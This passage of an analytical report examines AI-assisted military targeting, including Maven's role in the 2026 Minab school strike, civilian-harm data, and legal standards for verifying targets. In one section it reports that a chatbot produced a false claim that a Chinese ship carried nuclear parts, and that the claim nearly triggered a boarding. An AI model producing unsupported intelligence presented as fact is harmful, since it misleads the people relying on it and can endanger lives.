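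These accounts are consistent if Maven took the Minab site from the existing database and recommended it without having discovered it. Sorting database entries by type and priority doesn't necessarily require machine learning. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed, don't specify which function produced the recommendation, so it may have come from ordinary software that staff trusted as AI. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which Military Times puts at below 30 percent in poor conditions, would then be irrelevant, because the building's outline was probably clear enough and the error was in its label.

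Even less is known about Claude's role. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the opening attack. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents.

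The claim about 1,000 targets probably attributes the entire platform's output to Claude. None of these accounts describes anything Claude did with the Minab record. Claude might have summarised a file on the base or played no part.

Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but in the next sentence he says, citing a preliminary Central Command assessment, that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. "AI-generated" could mean that AI found the building, that it ranked an old entry, or only that the list came out of Maven.

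### When no warning looks like a check

According to CCTV's summary, American officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets, which it apparently did not do. This is the most specific evidence of deference to the system. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

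In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 old targets have changed use since analysts last checked them. If Maven compared every record with new images, flagged 80 percent of the changed sites and raised no false alarms, it would flag 16 and miss four. Each of the 984 targets without a warning would then have about a 0.4 percent chance of being a changed site. If Maven made no comparison, all 20 would go through, and the chance for each target would still be 2 percent. An officer would see a target with no warning in both cases, so it matters whether staff know which checks a program performs.

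This is operator deference by omission, because the staff would have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the record. It is also more serious than the error most experiments study, in which participants rely on an alarm that sometimes fails, because the staff at Central Command may have relied on an alarm that did not exist. Later upgrades that let Maven flag such inconsistencies suggest that it could not do so reliably in February. The mistaken belief would be understandable, since a platform that combines well over a hundred data sources appears to have compared them with one another.

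CNN's report complicates this explanation. Its three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them. The published accounts don't establish whether these alerts were in Maven or in a different program. If they were in Maven, at least some people had the warning that others were supposedly waiting for. Perhaps one group dismissed the alerts while developing targets, and another later saw the recommendations without them.

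One explanation is that staff misunderstood Maven and wrongly believed it had checked the record. The other is that officials dismissed a warning because they were in a hurry. In that case, they knew the record might be wrong and accepted the risk, which is closer to a tolerated error rate than to automation bias. No one has reported that these officials estimated how many targets would be wrong, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

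Rechecking would have been laborious but feasible. If half of 1,000 targets had carried an alert and each new check had taken two hours, the work would have taken 1,000 hours, or about 42 analysts working 12 hours a day for two days. According to the New York Times, the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the commands that run operations. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

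Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role. The specialists might have looked for signs of civilian life and found the school's website, whether or not Maven raised a warning.

Maven therefore probably contributed to the strike, by moving an old record quickly towards approval and by giving some staff false reassurance. The public evidence is not enough to estimate how much it contributed. A slower process would have left more time to find the mistake, but a building labelled as military beside a real naval base could easily have been put on a shorter, handwritten list too.

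### What the Pentagon has not released

An American official told AP that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, and CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." Of the officials who have spoken publicly, Cooper has come closest to doing so, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility for the August 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

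The formal investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July more than two dozen senators asked the Pentagon to release an unclassified version of the findings within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Earlier that month, AP had reported that much of the investigative work was complete and Central Command was reviewing the results.

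The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a conclusion that depends on what the law requires attackers to verify. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date for the Pentagon's report by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no date.

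The unpublished records could show who approved the school as a target, whether anyone vetted it, what Maven displayed about the age of the target's record, and who dismissed the alerts. None of this is publicly known. It is also unclear whether Israeli intelligence, which supplied many of the locations on the target lists, had any role in this one. Israel says it had no connection to the strike.

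### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a different AI error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

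The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence before reaching its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The format was familiar to readers, and apparently nothing in it prompted them to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo.

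Little else is known about how the analyst used AI. CNN's account, as others relay it, doesn't specify which chatbot the analyst used, what the question was, whether the answer contained any caveats or what the analyst did to check it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the conclusion up. That may be right, but the chatbot could also have misread a real entry or mistaken ordinary industrial equipment for nuclear parts. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", a judgement about what a boarding might have led to.

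In the ship case, the analyst made an error of commission by accepting a false statement that the software had produced, whereas in Minab the false statement was already in the database. The outcomes also differed because officials checked the underlying intelligence before boarding the ship. They may have done so because the boarding was a single operation with an obvious risk of conflict with China, while the school was one of about 1,000 targets that day.

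The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no joint standard for catching them. It is not known how often such errors occur or how many went unnoticed.

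## Does automated targeting reduce or increase civilian harm?

Published data can't yet show whether automated targeting has reduced or increased civilian deaths overall. The argument that it reduces them starts from the mistakes people make without it. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, the US military attacked a car because it believed the driver was a suicide bomber about to strike the airport. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the missile hit a courtyard where a family was present, killing ten civilians, including seven children.

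Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes this strike to confirmation bias, saying the operators read ambiguous information as evidence for what they already believed. She gives the same explanation for the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, give another example, a 2019 strike in Syria that killed dozens of women and children.

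### What software could catch

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) makes the most detailed case for the tools. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. US forces in Afghanistan had mistaken the civilians themselves for a target in about half of the incidents, although the forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. Better identification would help in such cases, but a more precise bomb wouldn't.

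That half is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, not of all strikes. If one strike in ten harmed civilians, about one in 20 would have been a misidentification.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four uses of AI to start with:

- Software could watch the area around a target and warn when someone enters it. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes people approaching from the side harder to see.
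- It could compare new images with the ones staff used to estimate civilian harm, and flag changes such as extra cars beside a building.
- It could detect that the vehicle a drone is following is no longer the one it was following earlier.
- It could recognise a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed. Australia's armed forces have tested this in the field.

All four are narrow tasks that require constant attention to detail, which people under stress are bad at. They also add a check to a strike that someone has already proposed, while Lavender and the Gospel mainly helped to propose more strikes.

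Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to the Kabul strike. A warning about people near the car might have saved the family, but it would not have shown that the driver was harmless. A record of civilian sites might have shown this, because he had reportedly stopped at his organisation's office that day. The US military counts visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a driver, but it had no equivalent process for counting visits to civilian sites in a driver's favour. Software could supply that evidence if the office was in its data. It is less certain that operators who expected a bombing at any moment would have acted on it, since the crew of the Vincennes fired even though their own system had the correct altitude.

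Some of these functions now exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool, demonstrated by Palantir in June 2025, that searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a proposed target. It always searches the global no-strike list, which can be out of date. The user sets the search radius, decides how often the search runs, and can add sources such as phone locations, recent photos or reports from aid groups. A commander in a hurry could therefore meet the requirement with a small radius and an old list. A related program uses AI to track civilians moving near a target.

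David Deptula, a retired American general who welcomes these tools, told the magazine that in 2015 approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. For some targets, planners had to be certain that no civilian would be harmed. Software that provides this assurance quickly would make each strike safer, but it would also allow strikes that the delay had prevented. Deptula doubts that the tools would be useful in a war with China, in which he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. The case for them is therefore strongest in slower campaigns, where staff have time to act on a warning.

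### More strikes at a lower error rate

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes and 15 percent hit the wrong target. It then adopts software that cuts the error rate to 5 percent and lets it carry out 1,000 strikes. The number of strikes on wrong targets rises from 15 to 50. To keep it at 15, the software would have to cut the error rate to 1.5 percent, because the error rate must fall by the same factor as the number of strikes rises.

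Strikes on the right target can kill bystanders too. The table uses assumed rates of four civilian deaths for each wrong strike and one for every five correct strikes.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong strikes | 15 | 50 |
| Civilians killed in wrong strikes | 60 | 200 |
| Civilians killed in correct strikes | 17 | 190 |
| Total civilian deaths | 77 | 390 |
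| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Both sides of the debate could cite this table, because deaths per strike fall by half while total deaths rise fivefold. Even if the software never misidentified anyone, 1,000 strikes would still kill 200 civilians, more than twice as many as before.

A defender of the software could answer that the force also hit 950 real targets instead of 85, so it killed fewer civilians per target. That is a good argument if the force had to destroy all 950 anyway, perhaps later and with less care, or if destroying them ended the war sooner. Deptula makes a similar point about a night in Afghanistan when strict rules stopped the United States from attacking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. The argument is weak if most of the extra targets were minor ones that nobody would have attacked without software to find them.

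The argument about volume also holds only if a shortage of targets was limiting the attacker. If the limit is bombs, aircraft or permission, faster software changes little. In Gaza, the limit does seem to have been targets. According to Just Security, Israel ran out of targets in earlier wars, but in just over two months from October 2023 it attacked roughly 25,000, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza.

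The evidence from Iran is less clear. Klare reports more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If only 1 percent were wrong, that would be about 130 wrong targets over that period. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. But Iran is a large state with many fixed bases, and the United States also struck thousands of targets in Iraq in 2003, with a much larger planning staff. Maven probably made the pace easier to sustain, but nobody has published an estimate of how many strikes there would have been without it.

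### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of such software is Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study of Somalia that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026. It reports that American special forces at Baledogle airbase received Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side of that date. The last row of this table comes from the summary of the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

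| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim that Maven caused the increase in deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he names several other changes that could have raised the death toll.

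Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians before and a little over 30 after. If the risk had stayed the same, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in four.

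The rules had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period already includes many strikes under the looser rules. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation. If its count is comparable with Airwars', the pace had already risen from about two strikes a month to nearly four before Maven could have had any effect. It then rose to more than six, and Maven might have contributed to that second increase.

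One of Amnesty's cases shows the same problem. The Intercept (2019) reports that a strike in Somalia on 12 November 2017 killed three civilian men, one of them a father of 13, who had gone out to irrigate farmland. Maven had not yet reached Somalia. Amnesty said the broader mandate had created the conditions for such incidents. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) told The Intercept that its increased operations had been effective.

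Maven probably played no part in some of the 153 strikes, because analysts in Somalia stopped using the early software for a time. The command may also have been taking less care in general. Maven's integration lead at the time told Katrina Manson, whose reporting is the source for the December date, that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The record of the 2017 software is also weak evidence about the platform the military uses now.

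The death counts are uncertain too. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence or an American admission. Shabibi's figures total at least 104 for the four years in his comparison alone, so they probably include weaker reports. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria could lead it to blame the United States for other forces' attacks. US forces have confirmed only five deaths, which is probably too low, since experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

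The comparison shows that civilian deaths did not visibly fall after Maven arrived. It can't show whether more or fewer people would have died without the software, because looser rules and more than twice as many strikes could easily hide a modest improvement in accuracy. In response to the investigation, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny mentions no supporting figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

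### A student killed in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. One of the strikes, in the Iraqi city of Al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as the civilian whose death the military had acknowledged. This appeared to be the first time any armed force had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted attack.

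The military acknowledges the death but does not accept that it was linked to AI. A spokesperson first told the reporters that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, says none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target.

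Even if Maven found the target, it may not have misidentified anything. Al-Rawi's brother said the missile hit a parked car a few metres from Al-Rawi. American forces said a secondary explosion also caused damage, according to Airwars' record of the incident in *Civilian Casualties*. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander near a real military target. In that case, the software would have helped find one more target to attack, and a warning about people nearby might have saved him.

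In January 2025, his family received a letter of condolence that didn't explain how he died. His brother says the US military paid no compensation.

### What a fair comparison would need

Investigators would first need to know what the software did in each strike. It might have found the target, ranked it, checked for civilians or only displayed a map, and each could affect civilian harm differently. Recording this seems feasible. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Staff could copy that label into the strike file, along with the software version.

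They would also need to check every strike for civilian harm, or a random sample, ideally without knowing which ones involved the software. If investigators look harder at strikes that journalists have linked to AI, those strikes will seem more harmful than the rest. Official totals are a poor substitute for these checks. For example, the Department of Defense's report on civilian casualties in 2024 counts only cases in which the department concluded that harm was "more likely than not".

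The strikes being compared must also be similar in other ways. Lewis and Ilachinski measure risk as the share of strikes that harm civilians, and warn that this share also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. Orders alone can also make a difference. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year after commanders tightened the rules for air strikes and checkpoints. A better test than Somalia would compare units that fought under the same rules but received the software at different times.

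Comparing strikes made with and without targeting software would require a large sample. If one strike in seven harmed civilians without the software and one in 14 did with it, investigators would need about 300 strikes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes, but if Maven supported almost all of them, very few are left for the comparison group. Investigators could still compare strikes in which staff ran extra checks for civilians with those in which they didn't.

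Another option is to give two groups of analysts the same old case files, including Kabul and Kunduz, and let only one group use the software. Including files on real military targets would show whether the software helps analysts distinguish civilians from military targets or only makes them reject more targets of both kinds. This would measure accuracy without risking anyone's life, but it would not measure the software's effect on the number of strikes. For that, investigators would need planning documents that show how many targets commanders expected to attack before they had the software, and what had limited them.

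The United States now collects and publishes less information about civilian harm. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped its database of civilian-harm records. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

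## How much error does the law of armed conflict allow?

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. If attackers kill civilians by mistake, their legal position depends on what they did beforehand to identify the target, and on whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have thought the target lawful. It is therefore hard to say whether officers may act on a list they know is 10 percent wrong.

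### The rules on identifying a target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, calls that phrase critical because it requires attackers to assess what a building is at the time of the attack.

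Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a home or a school, serves a military purpose, they must presume that it doesn't. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for its rule to apply.

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole district because fighters are somewhere in it. The ban also covers the use of weapons that attackers can't aim at such an objective or whose effects they can't limit as the Protocol requires.

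Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also call off or halt an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military one. Without the duty to verify, the doubt rule would be easy to evade, because an officer who never looked at the evidence would have no doubt. The officers who planned the Minab strike may have had no doubt, since their database labelled the school as military.

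### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, still applies to them. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch writes that the United States accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law.

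For decades, however, the United States rejected the doubt rule. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon objected that Article 52(3) made the attacker, rather than the defender, responsible for establishing how a building was used, although often only the defender knows. The 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual also denied that customary international law contained a presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this position in 2023, and the manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

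The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2005 study of customary law, recorded an Israeli view that the presumption of civilian status applies only when a commander has "significant" doubt, not when there is a slight possibility of a mistake. Some parties to Additional Protocol I read it similarly. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) covers only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the information.

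States also disagree about how much information an attacker has to collect. Kumar reports that Australia, France, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire, among others, think an attack requires accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilians' daily routines. The American manual requires people to act in good faith on the information available to them. This difference may matter more than the dispute over doubt, because attackers can't have doubts based on information they never collected.

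### How certain must a reasonable commander be?

In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Where it was unclear whether a victim was a civilian, the judges required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances, with the same information, could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This test protects commanders from being judged with hindsight, but they still have a separate duty to verify their targets.

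Officials and courts have described the necessary certainty in words. American rules of engagement for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2009 guidance, the ICRC rejected the criminal-trial standard and called for whatever certainty can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances. Israel's Supreme Court was stricter in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about each person's identity and activities and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. That case concerned planned strikes on individuals, so it is closer to the use of Lavender than rules written for a firefight are.

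Scholars have tried to be more precise. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, suggested in 2012 that armies could learn from the graded standards American courts apply to police searches, under which the evidence needed depends on the situation. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), also argue that the certainty required depends on circumstances such as the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

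A simple calculation shows where this reasoning can lead. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a fighter, *B* the benefit of killing a fighter and *H* the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *H* is nine times *B*, the attacker must be more than 90 percent certain. But if a commander considers a senior leader so important that *B* is nine times *H*, any certainty above 10 percent is enough, and almost nine in ten of the people attacked could be civilians. Few lawyers would accept this, because military advantage can't make it lawful to attack someone who is probably a civilian. The formula may help to decide how much extra certainty a dangerous strike needs, but it can't replace a minimum level of certainty for all strikes.

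It would be difficult to set the minimum level of certainty as a number, because officers rarely have a measured probability and a program's confidence score can be badly wrong, as the US Air Force found with its experimental software. A legal threshold of 90 percent might also encourage staff to stop checking once they reached it. No single number would suit both a soldier under fire and a planner with a week to decide.

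Verbal standards also have a drawback, because two officers could both claim "reasonable certainty" when one means 60 percent and the other 95. Software that marks people by score also needs a cut-off, so someone has to choose a number even if the law doesn't supply one. In the Israeli case, Abraham's sources said that number changed with the demand for targets.

### A list that is 10 percent wrong

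Suppose a commander has a list of 1,000 suspected fighters and knows from a random sample that about 100 of them are civilians, but not which ones. May the commander attack everyone on the list?

The main argument against this is that the duty to verify applies to each target, while the 10 percent error rate is an average across the whole list. The rate can also vary widely within the list, because people who only just reach the cut-off are more likely to be civilians than people with high scores.

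The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in 1977. Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, only 499 paid, so any given spectator probably sneaked in. Most people still think a court should not make a randomly chosen spectator pay, because none of the evidence is about that person. Lavender's scores used data about each individual, so they were better evidence than a head count. But an officer who sees only a name on a list can't assess that data, and can't know whether the score rests on a shared phone or a mistranslated message.

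Defenders of such lists can reply that all intelligence contains errors, because informants lie and analysts misread images. The law generally allows soldiers to shoot an approaching gunman when they are 90 percent sure he is an enemy, at least if there is no time to learn more. If 1,000 soldiers each shoot someone on that basis, about 100 of the people shot will not be enemies, but nobody would conclude that all 1,000 decisions were unlawful. It would be strange if the same decisions became unlawful because someone listed the targets and measured the error rate.

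Looking at averages has some legal support. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures doesn't necessarily mean they are inadequate.

This reply shows that a known error rate doesn't by itself make a list unlawful, but it doesn't justify dropping feasible checks. The soldier is 90 percent sure after using all the evidence there was time to consider. Lavender's 10 percent was the error rate before officers reviewed individual names, and Abraham's sources said that commanders treated it as a reason to shorten that review. A 10 percent error rate can be lawful if it remains after feasible checks, but not if commanders use it as a reason to skip them.

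Civil defence workers are normally civilians in law, and so are most police officers. If staff counted some of them as Hamas operatives when they checked the sample, the legally relevant error rate was higher than 10 percent.

### Time, staff and better sources

Britain's declaration on ratifying the Protocol defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a rocket crew is about to fire, a commander may have a minute to decide. A strike on a junior militant asleep at home is usually less urgent. The Israeli military reportedly waited for such men to come home before bombing them, and it could have used that time to look at the evidence.

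The number of targets makes this harder. If a proper check took one hour, 21 analysts working 12-hour days would need about four days to check 1,000 names, and 100 analysts would need a month to check all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak. A commander might have good military reasons not to wait a month, but could still attack the people whom staff had checked and leave the rest for later. A shortage of analysts therefore limits how many people a force can lawfully attack in a week more than it lowers the standard for each of them. The argument that delay would let the enemy regroup is stronger, but it is much weaker for minor targets whom the force had not tracked before the war.

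Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in Gaza in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to assess targets at any time. If they divided the work equally, each would have had about 17 minutes per target, and he finds it implausible that so few people could have reviewed strikes diligently at that pace. His staffing figure is a guess based on an Israeli academic's estimate, and the military probably already knew some of the sites.

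Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to the article that having a lawyer review every file is good practice when feasible but not always possible in a large war, and that trained commanders can make many of these decisions themselves. Cox is right, and the duty in Article 57 does not specifically require a lawyer, but someone still has to verify the target. Elliott answered that few of the targets can have been urgent, because no Israeli troops were in Gaza yet and the main threat came from rockets.

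The duty also depends on a person's authority. Kumar quotes commentators who point out that a measure can be feasible for a very senior commander but beyond the power of a junior one. An officer who has 20 seconds per name can't order new surveillance, but the superior who set the pace can slow it down. The legal responsibility for a hurried review may therefore lie mainly with the people who designed it.

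Better tools can make the duty to verify targets more demanding. When comparing a target with new satellite images took an analyst hours, a commander might have argued that it was not feasible for a long list. If software can do it in seconds, an armed force that has the software can no longer make that argument. The same applies to searching for schools near a proposed target. Although automated targeting makes faster attacks easier, an attack on a building that nobody looked up becomes harder to defend.

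### The school in Minab

The Minab school was a fixed site, visible in commercial satellite images, and the attackers had chosen when to start the war, so checking the target would have been easier than identifying one man in Gaza.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement published after the first reports of the American inquiry, concludes that the strike violated the laws of war and can't be called "a blameless mistake". It cites the duty to take all feasible precautions, which applies even if nobody meant to hit a school. Amnesty International also found a failure to take precautions. According to its evidence, guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so a stray missile is unlikely.

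Just Security reaches a similar conclusion but separates two possible violations. The first is attacking a civilian object, which on its face breaches the principle of distinction, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military satisfies the obligation. The second is failing to verify the target. Just Security finds the use of data that was years out of date hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify. It also says the presumption of civilian status plainly covers the school. That is true of the building as it stood in 2026, but the presumption applies only if the attacker knows enough to doubt that the target is military, so the failure to verify is the stronger charge.

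Three missiles reportedly struck the compound in succession. After the first, the principal is said to have moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. If officers saw signs of children after the first explosion and could still have stopped the other missiles, they had a duty to do so. They may have had no chance to stop them if they had launched all three together.

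The UN fact-finding mission went further, finding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, as Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. In passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission described the failure as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. This means that the attackers aimed at the building and recklessly failed to establish what it was, but did not necessarily know it was a school.

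The mission received no answers from the United States and had no access to the US investigation. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict.

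The mission found that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, but that name for the crime is open to question, because the missile was aimed at one particular building and the usual example is shelling a whole district. The name fits the words of Article 51(4), because the school was not a military objective. It fits less well if "indiscriminate" means attacking without caring what one hits, in which case whether it applies depends on how little the attackers cared about checking the target.

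Nobody has published the number of wrong targets. If the school was the only one among about 1,000 targets on the first day, the error rate was 0.1 percent, and a defender of the campaign could use the argument about averages. But a low average would be a poor defence if staff knew that old records were a problem and could check them quickly.

### Mistake, recklessness and intent

In June President Trump said of the school that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", Lotz reports. Even if both statements are true, the United States may still be responsible as a state. In 2004 a claims commission held Eritrea liable for an air strike that hit a school and the surrounding neighbourhood in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. The commission found that Eritrea had failed to take all feasible precautions, without finding that it had aimed at civilians.

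Convicting a person of a war crime requires proof of their state of mind. The table applies the main categories of mental state to an officer who approves a strike on a school because of an old record.

| State of mind | What the officer did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Made every feasible check and found nothing wrong | No crime |
| Negligence | Never thought to check the age of the record, but should have | Usually no war crime; an American officer could face a charge of dereliction of duty |
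| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk that the record was wrong and approved the strike without a good reason | A war crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, but probably not under American military law |
| Knowledge or intent | Knew it was a school in use | A war crime under every approach |

Lawyers disagree most about recklessness. Kumar cites the Galić case, in which the judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The ICRC takes the same view. American military lawyers generally read "wilfully" to mean deliberately. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because they had not hit the hospital intentionally.

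The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is also strict. It normally requires intent and knowledge, and an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard, as Just Security explains. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it could try the Minab case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would need to prove only that someone knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform it.

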